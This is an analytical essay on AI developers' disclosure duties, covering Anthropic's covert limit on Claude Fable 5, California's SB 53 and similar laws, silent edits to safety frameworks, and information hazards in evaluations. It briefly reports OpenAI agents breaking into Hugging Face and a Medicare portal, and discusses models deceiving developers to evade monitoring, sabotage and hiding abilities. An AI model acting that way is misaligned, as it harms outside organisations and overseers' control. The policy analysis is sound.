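One public monitor could watch a model for a few dollars a year and alert every customer, so they wouldn't all have to run their own tests. This is the best argument for excusing silence about detectable changes, and a monitor would reduce the harm, especially for customers who can retest quickly. An alert would still be a poor substitute for a notice from the developer, because customers wouldn't know what to retest. If 1,000 customers each spent $3 on new answers, they would spend $3,000 before anyone had judged a reply, and they would learn less than the developer could have told them in a sentence. The helpline, for example, would want to know that the company had retrained the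 model on conversations about self-harm, so that it could check those first.

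## Is a hidden limit acceptable if the documentation mentions it?

A filter that acts only on rare requests is very hard for outsiders to detect. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model with such a filter and disclosed the filter the same day, in a 319-page system card. Users could find out that the filter existed, but not whether it had affected their own work.

### The fourth safeguard

Claude Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June with new safeguards in four areas. Three were visible. If a request seemed to concern cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train another), the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

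The fourth area was the development of frontier language models, including the software that trains them and the design of AI chips. Anthropic has since replaced its original description of this safeguard, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes it. Anthropic wrote that it would limit the model's effectiveness on such requests, that Fable 5 would not switch to another model, and that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic's software would alter the request or adjust the model to make the answer less useful.

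Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could be large. If traffic means requests, Anthropic would weaken 300 answers in every million. If all 300 went to 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average share of the requests, or 1,000 in every million, then 30% of their answers would be weaker. Companies that train models are probably heavy users, so the true percentage may have been lower. If they sent ten times the average, it would be 3%.

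In its launch post, Anthropic listed only the three visible areas and promised that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs". It added that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners. The hidden limit didn't cause a switch either, so anyone relying on the post would have assumed that a session affected by it performed as well as Mythos 5. The omission made almost no difference to the average, but it made the post misleadingly incomplete for customers who build language models.

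### The backlash and the reversal

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the criticism began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House policy adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to protect a monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, a former co-lead of Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating such capabilities slows science.

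Some critics objected to any limit on AI research, visible or not. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Others objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert found Anthropic's visible limits on cybersecurity and biology frustrating but accepted that it was entitled to them. A Reddit user quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* thought a refusal would have been "fair enough", but compared the hidden limit to "taking your money and poisoning your code base".

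Anthropic backed down on 10 June, when a spokesperson told Fortune "We made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. From that week, flagged requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. The company revised the system card on 11 June.

The correction was quick and fairly frank, but the revised card is a poor record of what happened. Anthropic's changelog entry links to the company's public statement but does not mention that the first version was hidden from users.

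### General notice and notice in the instance

Anthropic disclosed that the policy might affect users, but it concealed each use from the person affected.

General notice is sometimes enough. In a placebo-controlled drug trial, volunteers agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a dummy pill. Giving some of them the dummy pill doesn't deceive them, because they knew this could happen. Some psychologists use a stronger version called authorised deception. They warn volunteers beforehand that the description of the experiment is inaccurate in some way, ask whether they still want to take part, and explain everything afterwards.

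These arrangements depend on more than a published warning. The researchers explain the uncertainty to each volunteer, who can decline to take part. An independent ethics committee reviews the plan first. In an emergency during a drug trial, a doctor can find out which pill a patient took.

Fable 5's users had hardly any of these protections. Anthropic put the notice in a document that few customers read and did not ask anyone to agree to the limit. Its terms of service prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and a customer who broke that rule could expect Anthropic to refuse requests or close the account. But customers who accepted that rule did not agree to receive secretly weakened answers whenever a filter flagged them for possibly building a competing model.

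A trial volunteer also knows not to count on the pill, whereas someone who asks a model for working code usually means to use it. A closer comparison would be a pharmacy that suspects a few customers of reselling painkillers. It puts up a sign saying that it will dilute the medicine of anyone it suspects, without telling them. The sign gives every customer general notice, but it protects them only by giving them the chance to avoid the pharmacy altogether. A patient whom the pharmacist wrongly suspects still takes too weak a dose, and her doctor may conclude that the drug doesn't work. If the pharmacist had refused to serve her, she could have complained or gone to another pharmacy.

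General notice works better when people can safely do without the missing detail. For example, an employer might tell staff that it will occasionally send fake phishing emails to see who clicks. An employee loses little by not knowing which emails are fake, since she should be careful with all of them, and she usually finds out as soon as she clicks.

### What could a wrongly flagged user have known?

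Suppose a researcher who has read the whole card studies how training data affects a model's safety. Her work involves much of the same software as building a frontier model, so a filter could easily confuse the two.

Suppose she sends Fable 5 1,000 requests and the filter wrongly flags 50 of them. Half of the 50 weakened answers are noticeably poor. So are 10% of the answers to her other 950 requests, because models make ordinary mistakes. She sees 25 + 95 = 120 poor answers. The filter caused about one in five of them, but she can't tell which.

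The other 25 weakened answers look fine, and they may do more damage because she has no particular reason to check them. If she is comparing two training methods and the model writes a slightly worse program for one of them, she could publish a false finding that the other method is better.

Testing the model would not have helped her much, since she had no unrestricted copy of Fable 5 and no earlier answers to compare. She could have asked Opus 4.8 the same questions. A better answer from the weaker model would have been a clue, but it could also have been chance. She also couldn't appeal a flag she couldn't see, so Anthropic would have missed many of the complaints that help a company correct an overcautious filter.

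Even the general notice was so vague that journalists described the limit in incompatible ways. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that the software would default to a less capable model, which Anthropic had expressly ruled out. Gizmodo reported that it would produce "faulty results", a stronger claim than Anthropic's own phrase about limiting effectiveness. The difference would matter to the researcher because a less capable model would still be meant to give her correct answers, while deliberately faulty code would be meant to mislead her.

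In Anthropic's testing, early prototypes of the limit made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. Anthropic, which studies whether its models might have welfare, treated this as apparent distress. The released version did not increase the signs of distress, but that is weak evidence of how much worse the model's code became.

### The case for hiding it

Anthropic restricted these requests partly because it was concerned that Claude would speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks but may lack comparable safeguards, although it was unsure how severe this danger was. Its terms already prohibited the work, but a written rule does little to stop people who are willing to break it. A spokesperson later added a national security reason. The United States and its allies lead in AI chips and the software that runs them, and Anthropic did not want adversaries to use Claude to improve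 their own chips.

Anthropic later explained why it hid the limit, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release the model quickly, while affecting very few innocent users.

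A hidden filter has the advantage of being harder to evade. Someone trying to get past a visible filter can send 200 rewordings of a forbidden request and see within minutes which ones get through. To resist that, the company has to block many innocent requests as well. If the filter is hidden, the evader has to judge the quality of 200 answers without ever having seen the model at full strength. When Anthropic apologized, it warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the visible version.

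The company also deserves some credit for disclosing the limit, which outsiders would probably not have discovered for a long time, if ever. If companies face outrage for admitting to a hidden limit but not for saying nothing, the next one may say nothing. Disclosing a hidden limit is therefore better than concealing it, but disclosure doesn't make the limit acceptable.

### The replies

Hiding the limit is probably less effective against its intended targets than against other users. A large AI company can run the code it receives, measure its speed and have specialists compare it with the work of other models, while a doctoral student usually has to trust the code. A determined rival might therefore have worked around the limit while honest researchers were harmed by it, although a rival that had never seen the unrestricted model could have failed to notice that some answers were weaker.

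Anthropic also used visible limits for cybersecurity and biology, where someone who got past the filter might attack a hospital's computers or get help with a weapon. If visible filters were good enough for those dangers, it is hard to see why language-model development needed a secret one. Anthropic's main explanation was that it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. But it could have released the model with a broad, visible filter and narrowed it later. It took that approach with biology from the start, and announced a visible filter for language-model development within two days.

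A visible filter interrupts more people, but each interruption does less harm. The researcher would know that Opus 4.8 had answered, and could check the answer, rephrase the question or use another company's model. Even if the visible filter flagged ten times as many of her requests, she would probably be better off than with 50 secretly weakened answers.

Hidden limits also make people doubt unaltered answers. The limit affected about 0.03% of traffic, so nearly every user who suspected interference would have been wrong, but they could not confirm this. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Researchers who felt the same way could either spend time checking every answer or stop using Fable 5 for this work.

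The doubt could have weakened one of Anthropic's own safety checks. In the same card, the company considers the risk that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers. It lists several protections, including one it rates as weak: those developers would probably notice "clumsy or inexplicable actions". If the model had a hidden limit, they might have attributed such actions to the limit and not investigated further.

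The suspicion of commercial self-interest is harder to settle. The limit applied to work that could help Anthropic's competitors, while Anthropic's own staff used the underlying model extensively every day. The company had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public that month. A company might build the same filter whether it feared careless rivals or just wanted fewer rivals. If the filter is visible, outsiders can at least collect the requests it blocks and check whether they fit the stated reason.

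General notice therefore did not make this limit acceptable. It left innocent users relying on answers that Anthropic had deliberately made worse, when a visible alternative was available. If a company couldn't reveal each flag immediately, a better compromise would be to tell customers later, for example by sending the researcher a monthly list of the answers it had weakened. Someone trying to evade the limit couldn't use a monthly list to test 200 rewordings in an afternoon, and the researcher could recheck her results before publishing them. But she might already have wasted weeks, so immediate notice would still be better for her.

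### What Anthropic states now

The revised June card describes a different notice for each kind of product. In Anthropic's own apps, the system switches to Opus and tells the user which model it has chosen. Constellation Research quotes the company as saying that the reply will be labeled with the name of the model that answered. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason category. Developers can instead choose an automatic switch to another model, which is recorded in the API response. People who use a product built on the API may still not find out, because its developer decides whether to show them the notice.

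In its card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of areas where safeguards block some tasks. It says the new model's cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but still block some harmless work. The executive summary and introduction do not mention language-model development, and the introduction no longer has the section on new safeguards in which Anthropic disclosed the hidden limit in June. An AI researcher who reads only those pages will not learn whether the visible limit on her field still applies.

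## What does the law require developers to disclose?

Before 2026, a frontier developer that released a model without a system card usually broke a voluntary commitment at most. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, made part of that commitment a legal duty. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. The three state laws mainly aim to prevent disasters, so they would do little to help the researcher whose code a hidden filter had weakened, or the helpline choosing a model.

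### Whom California's law covers

California's SB 53 followed a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom asked a group of experts for a policy framework instead. Staff at the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the important duties apply to large developers, and the section on fines covers only them.

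Computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the computing threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" narrows the disclosure requirement much further. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A model that gives harmful replies to 3% of distressed helpline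 callers doesn't pose a catastrophic risk under this definition, however many helplines use it.

### What the public gets, and when

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Every frontier developer must disclose basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and what else it did to follow its safety framework. A developer can meet these requirements by publishing a system card that contains this information.

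The launch-day deadline directly addresses the late model cards of 2025. A company can't deploy a model while its report is still "forthcoming", and the statute has no exception for experimental releases. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A free public trial would probably count as deployment, while a small test with outside evaluators would not.

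The law is less clear about Google's Deep Think update of 12 February 2026. If the service was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that model is above the computing threshold, the report was arguably due that day, a week before Google published the card. The statute doesn't define "substantially modified", so Google could reply that Gemini 3.1 Pro was a modest revision of Gemini 3 Pro. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial. Each company therefore sets its own test, and smaller frontier developers don't have to publish one.

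Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This is close to what McCaslin and colleagues recommended for biological tests, except that no outsider has to confirm that the redaction was justified. Developers can omit details more easily by leaving them out of summaries. The law requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a company can leave out a test with unfavorable results without redacting anything or having to explain the omission.

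Martinez (2025) notes that the right to redact covers only published documents. A developer that tests its models with a partner's confidential material could therefore be legally required to report information that its contract forbids it to disclose.

SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements by developers about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban probably covers half-truths, since they can mislead, but not pure omissions, since they involve no statement.

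### What goes only to the state

Every three months, or on another schedule that it chooses and reports to the office, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The public can't obtain these summaries, because the law exempts them from California's open-records rules. Through this tiered disclosure, the state can learn about models that outsiders may not know exist.

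Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

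If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Most of the 2026 break-ins would probably not qualify, because nobody died or was hurt. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face might fit the last category, but someone would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than merely evaded it. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal fits even less easily. Even if it qualified, the ordinary report would go to California's emergency office, and these provisions don't require a developer to warn the organisation that its model broke into.

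The deadline also depends on when a developer "discovers" an incident. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* lists this among the terms the law leaves undefined. Assuming the Hugging Face attack did qualify, OpenAI's report was due on 4 August if OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it found evidence that its own agents were responsible. If the monitoring alert of 27 June counted as discovery, the report was due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

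Employees are another possible source of information. Developers cannot legally punish staff who work on these risks for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. This protection doesn't cover telling a newspaper.

Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, which go up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in the "large" category, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A company could treat one fine as a cost of launching early, although fines for several violations would add up and the publicity might hurt more.

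### Europe, New York and Illinois

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Its Code of Practice sets out a detailed way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements.

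California requires developers to publish their main safety report, while signatories to the Code must send theirs to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, by the time the model goes on the market. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signatories must update the report when they have reason to think their justification for accepting the risk no longer holds, and usually at least every six months for their most capable models. According to Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), signatories must also review their frameworks every year and send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed.

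Unlike SB 53, the AI Act also requires developers to give companies that build a model into their own systems enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. This could cover weaknesses that fall far short of catastrophic risk. A European helpline building a service on a model would have a much stronger legal claim to relevant safety information than one in California, though not necessarily to a particular test result.

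New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said it would require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, create an oversight office, and set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state amended the law in 2026 to bring it closer to California's.

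Illinois followed with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026. It copies much of the Californian law, including the size thresholds and the launch-day report, and requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that the full audit report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, while the public gets a redacted summary. The ban on false statements takes effect in 2027 and most other duties in 2028. OpenAI endorsed the law, and Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* notes that the state passed it despite strong opposition from the Trump administration.

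| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | New or substantially modified frontier model | Public | On or before deployment | Up to $1 million per violation (large developers) |
| | Material change to safety framework | Public | 30 days | Same |
| | Assessment of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or the developer's own schedule | Same |
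| | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Same |
| EU AI Act and Code | New model with systemic risk | AI Office | By the time it goes on the market | Under the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| | Updated safety framework | AI Office | Five business days | Same |
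| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety incident | State government | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (mostly from 2028) | New or substantially modified frontier model | Public | On or before deployment | Civil action by the attorney general |
| | Critical safety incident | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Same |
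| | Independent audit | Full report to the same two bodies; summary to the public | Yearly | Same |

An EU fine could be much larger than a Californian one. Three percent of turnover is €15 million for a company with €500 million in turnover, and €600 million for one with €20 billion.

### Three events under these rules

In the easiest case, a developer with $2 billion in revenue launches a model above the 10²⁶ threshold in 2028, when all four sets of rules apply. By launch day the developer must have published a transparency report and given the AI Office a fuller one. In the public report, it must summarise its assessment of whether the model could help with a biological weapon, if its framework covers that risk, but it doesn't have to mention invented facts, prompt injection or replies to suicidal users. The developer could meet the state requirements with a few accurate paragraphs.

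Two months later the developer edits the system prompt of its chat app to make replies shorter, and harmful replies to distressed users rise from 1% to 2.5%. The weights are the same, so the developer would probably conclude that it hasn't substantially modified the model. None of the three state laws clearly requires a notice. The answer might change if the edit removed an instruction that the developer relied on to block help with weapons. That could breach the developer's own framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow, and undermine the justification in its report to the AI Office.

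The following month, the developer finds a more serious problem. Its launch report concluded that the model could not give expert-level help with a biological weapon, but a new test suggests that it can. Nobody has used the model this way. SB 53 doesn't expressly require the developer to correct the launch report. The test result isn't a critical safety incident, because no one has been harmed and the model hasn't deceived its developer. The original conclusion may also be exempt from the ban on misleading statements, if the developer reached it reasonably and in good faith.

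The developer still can't ignore the result. Its framework may require new safeguards, and failing to add them would be a violation. If it repeats the old conclusion to customers, it can no longer claim good faith. It also has to tell the AI Office, since the new test undermines the reason for accepting the risk. But a Californian who reads the transparency report that month could still find the old conclusion there, and the attorney general would have to argue that leaving it up amounted to making the statement again. Under the five-question test, this would clearly be wrongful withholding unless the developer at least told the public that the old conclusion no longer held.

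### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect, when a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had violated it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it classed as "High" risk in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

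The Midas Project argued that this classification also required safeguards that OpenAI didn't appear to have put in place before release. OpenAI's framework calls for these safeguards on models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. If the group is right, OpenAI broke its own framework, and doing so has been a breach of state law since January.

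OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the point in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card, where it wrote that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability in testing, and that internal experts agreed.

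Critics objected to both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the relevant documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

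OpenAI's reading may be a sensible safety rule, since a model that can't work alone for long is probably less capable of sabotage. But a system card is a poor place to announce it, because someone who had read only the framework could reasonably have expected the extra safeguards and would have learned of the narrower rule on the day OpenAI relied on it. If the card changed the rule rather than explaining it, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

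Ambiguity might also help OpenAI less than it seems to. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to the ban on misleading statements. The law separately penalises failure to follow a framework, without that exemption. But a court would still have to decide what the framework required, and a vague one is harder to break, so companies that write precise commitments take on more legal risk.

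The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A lack of news therefore would not mean that the office had cleared OpenAI. Johnston of the Midas Project called the possible violation embarrassing because SB 53 demands so little. He said a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it, and change it as needed.

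### How much do frameworks change without notice?

Companies can rewrite the plans that bind them, so customers and regulators need to know when they do. Zhu's study is the first systematic attempt to measure how many changes companies don't announce. He collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and whatever each company had published to explain its revisions. Seven developers had at least two labelled versions. From these seven, he compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, tracing 710 commitments.

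Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences. He then asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn of the change. Suppose a company promises in its framework to run tests every three months, then changes this to every six months in the next version. The change is announced if the changelog states the new interval, partially announced if the changelog mentions only "updates to our testing schedule", and silent if the changelog doesn't mention testing.

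Eight of the twelve pairs came with some explanation, and these contained 392 material changes:

| Status | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 140 | 36% |
| Partially announced | 134 | 34% |
| Silent | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline figure of 64% silent changes combines the last two rows. The 30% figure is closer to what most people would mean by "silent", since readers of a partial announcement at least know where to look. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no explanation for any of them.

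Some of the examples are more troubling than the averages. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's policy defined one threshold as AI substantially accelerating research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates", yet the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI once committed to keep enabling outside research and government access. The next version of its policy made outside evaluation discretionary, and its twelve-item changelog did not include this change.

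Across all twelve pairs, leaving out newly added commitments, 230 of 306 material changes (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. By the stricter measure, companies made 70% of these changes silently, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened commitments. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings, because the staff who write changelogs may be more interested in what they have added.

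The results depend on judgement. Claude models did much of the coding, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. When he rechecked disputed cases, he moved 84 changes from silent to partially announced. Two other Claude models agreed well with him on which changes were material, but much less on whether a company had fully announced them. Counting by section instead of by commitment also lowers the share to 49% on the strict measure and 20% on the lenient one. The finding that companies leave many changes unexplained is more reliable than any exact percentage.

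A silent change to a framework is also easier to discover than a silent change to a model, because anyone with both versions can compare them in minutes. The fourth of the five questions, whether people could have learned of the change otherwise, therefore often favours the developer, unless the old text has disappeared. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without a new version label, two of them with material changes. Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of a compliance document, so readers could see its changelog but couldn't check it.

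SB 53 has not clearly reduced silent changes. On the strict measure, 60% of changes were silent in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it, although eight revisions are too few to show a trend. The law requires a company to explain why its framework changed, but the company can do that at length without listing what it dropped. Anthropic did something like this in its largest revision, which explained in detail why it had loosened some commitments but gave no indication of 27 of the 86 material changes.

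Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy showing every deletion and insertion would also work, and it takes little effort because software can produce it automatically. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest. A list is still better for most readers, because a marked-up copy leaves them to work out which edits matter.

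### What California has not settled

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Developers know most about their models, so the state trusts them to design safety practices and publish the evidence, then checks their claims. The report was finished more than a year after the law passed, and the basic choices it identifies were still open: which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incoming reports of incidents. (Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state's emergency office.)

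The level of detail in a company's framework matters most for selective disclosure. If officials accept a framework that promises "appropriate" testing, the company can drop an unfavourable test without breaking any rule. If they insist on named tests and thresholds, outsiders can check the transparency report against the framework and notice what is missing. But very specific rules go out of date quickly. *Regulating the Frontier*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute (Bailey, 2026), supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

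Checking the companies' claims also requires qualified auditors. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on independent auditing. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that one creates a framework for outside assessments and the other a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence. On 18 November he released recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during and after training. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they would also widen incident reporting. These are proposals, so the narrow definition of an incident still applies.

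Congress could change these requirements. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes several bipartisan bills that would require audits and incident reports. None had become law by late November, and the federal government's own testing framework is voluntary and confidential. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that the state laws would let developers meet some state duties by following a substantially equivalent federal standard. In California this option applies to incident reports, and a developer that chose it and then broke the federal rule would also be breaking state law.

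From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report may help legislators judge how common these incidents are. But the office has to combine the incidents and remove identifying details, so a hospital comparing two developers won't be able to tell from the report which of them had the incidents.

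## Do security risks justify withholding evaluation results?

The 2023 voluntary commitments asked companies to report dangerous-capability tests only where it was responsible to do so, and the state laws let developers redact published reports for security reasons. Both exceptions address a real danger, since attackers can read system cards too. How much secrecy this danger justifies depends on which part of an evaluation a company wants to withhold.

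### How a true result can do harm

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Some of his categories apply well to safety testing. A data hazard is dangerous detail, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that, even without details, is enough to start someone working on something harmful. An attention hazard arises when someone points to information that is already public, which saves an attacker from having to search for it.

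Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking ability, and the model finds a flaw in software that many hospitals use. Code that exploits the flaw is a data hazard until the hospitals install a patch, and the news that a model can find such flaws is an idea hazard. If the developer also lists 40 known tricks for getting past the model's filter and marks the two that still work, it creates an attention hazard.

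*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, offers a way to weigh the harm of publication against the benefit, which Bostrom's categories don't. Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have got the information anyway or can't use it. Defenders gain a lot if they can find a remedy and get it to everyone who needs it. Publishing software flaws often favours defenders, because the maker can send out a patch, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI research. For example, AI can be used to imitate a familiar voice on the phone, and a software patch can't remove people's tendency to trust that voice.

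The security argument for withholding results is stronger for models that people can download. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can fix a filter for every customer at once and then describe the old weakness fairly safely, unless the same trick works on other companies' models. Downloaded copies keep their weaknesses, so attackers can use a published way around their safeguards for years.

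Anthropic made a narrow version of the security argument in June 2026, when it defended Fable 5's hidden limit by saying that people can probe a safeguard they can see. A report listing exactly which requests a filter misses would save attackers that probing. But attackers can already query a model that is on sale, and they can tell whether an attack worked without asking clinicians. A helpline that wants to know how often the model harms callers depends much more on the developer's report.

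### Five things a developer could withhold

| Information | How publishing it could do harm | How far security justifies withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| That the developer ran a test | It shows which dangers the developer looks for | Hardly ever |
| The overall result | It may show that a model is worth misusing or a safeguard worth attacking | For a short time, while the developer repairs a serious weakness |
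| The method | It may include a working way round the safeguards | Only for the steps that an attacker could copy |
| The questions | They can spoil the test, and some contain dangerous information | Usually, apart from harmless examples |
| Harmful outputs | They may be usable instructions or attack code | Nearly always |

The security argument for withholding results works best for harmful outputs. If a model has written working steps for making a nerve agent, a customer who knows this learns nothing else useful from reading the steps.

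A second problem is that published test questions can contaminate training data. Suppose a safeguard test has 200 harmful requests, and the model refuses 80% of harmful requests that weren't in its training data. If 100 of the 200 were in that data, paired with suitable refusals, the model may refuse all of those and 80 of the rest, for a score of 90%. Its measured failure rate would fall from 20% to 10%, but attackers who write their own requests would succeed as often as before. This is a good reason to keep most questions private and replace them regularly, but it doesn't justify withholding the score.

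Some details of an evaluation's method are riskier to publish than others. Most items on the STREAM checklist for biological tests, such as the grading method and the number of runs, are of little use to an attacker, but the exact prompt that got past the model's filter is very useful.

Overall results are the most disputed category. Selling a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon is more dangerous than announcing that it does, so a developer that fears terrorists could learn from the announcement which product to buy should restrict the model before it restricts the result. Developers' practice also counts against withholding these results. In its June card, Anthropic reported that the model had reached the CB-1 weapons threshold, and it published the poor browsing result before it deployed a fix.

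Whether security risks justify withholding a result can depend on how much detail the developer would disclose and when. A developer that names the language in which its biology filter fails shows attackers how to get past it. The developer could instead say that the filter misses some requests and that it expects to fix the problem within two weeks, which would help attackers far less and still let customers wait for the fix.

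Disclosing which tests exist could reveal gaps, since attackers might turn to a danger that the developer doesn't test for. But broad headings such as "biology" or "cyberattack" would reveal little that published safety frameworks don't. A government might have a better case for secrecy if a test's subject would expose what its spies know about a foreign weapon.

### Secrecy with a recipient and a deadline

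Security researchers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, gives the maker time to repair it and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. If the maker repairs the flaw in that time, the team usually waits 30 days after the repair before publishing the details, so that users can install the update. In 2025 the team also began announcing, about a week after each report, which company and product were affected and when the deadline would expire.

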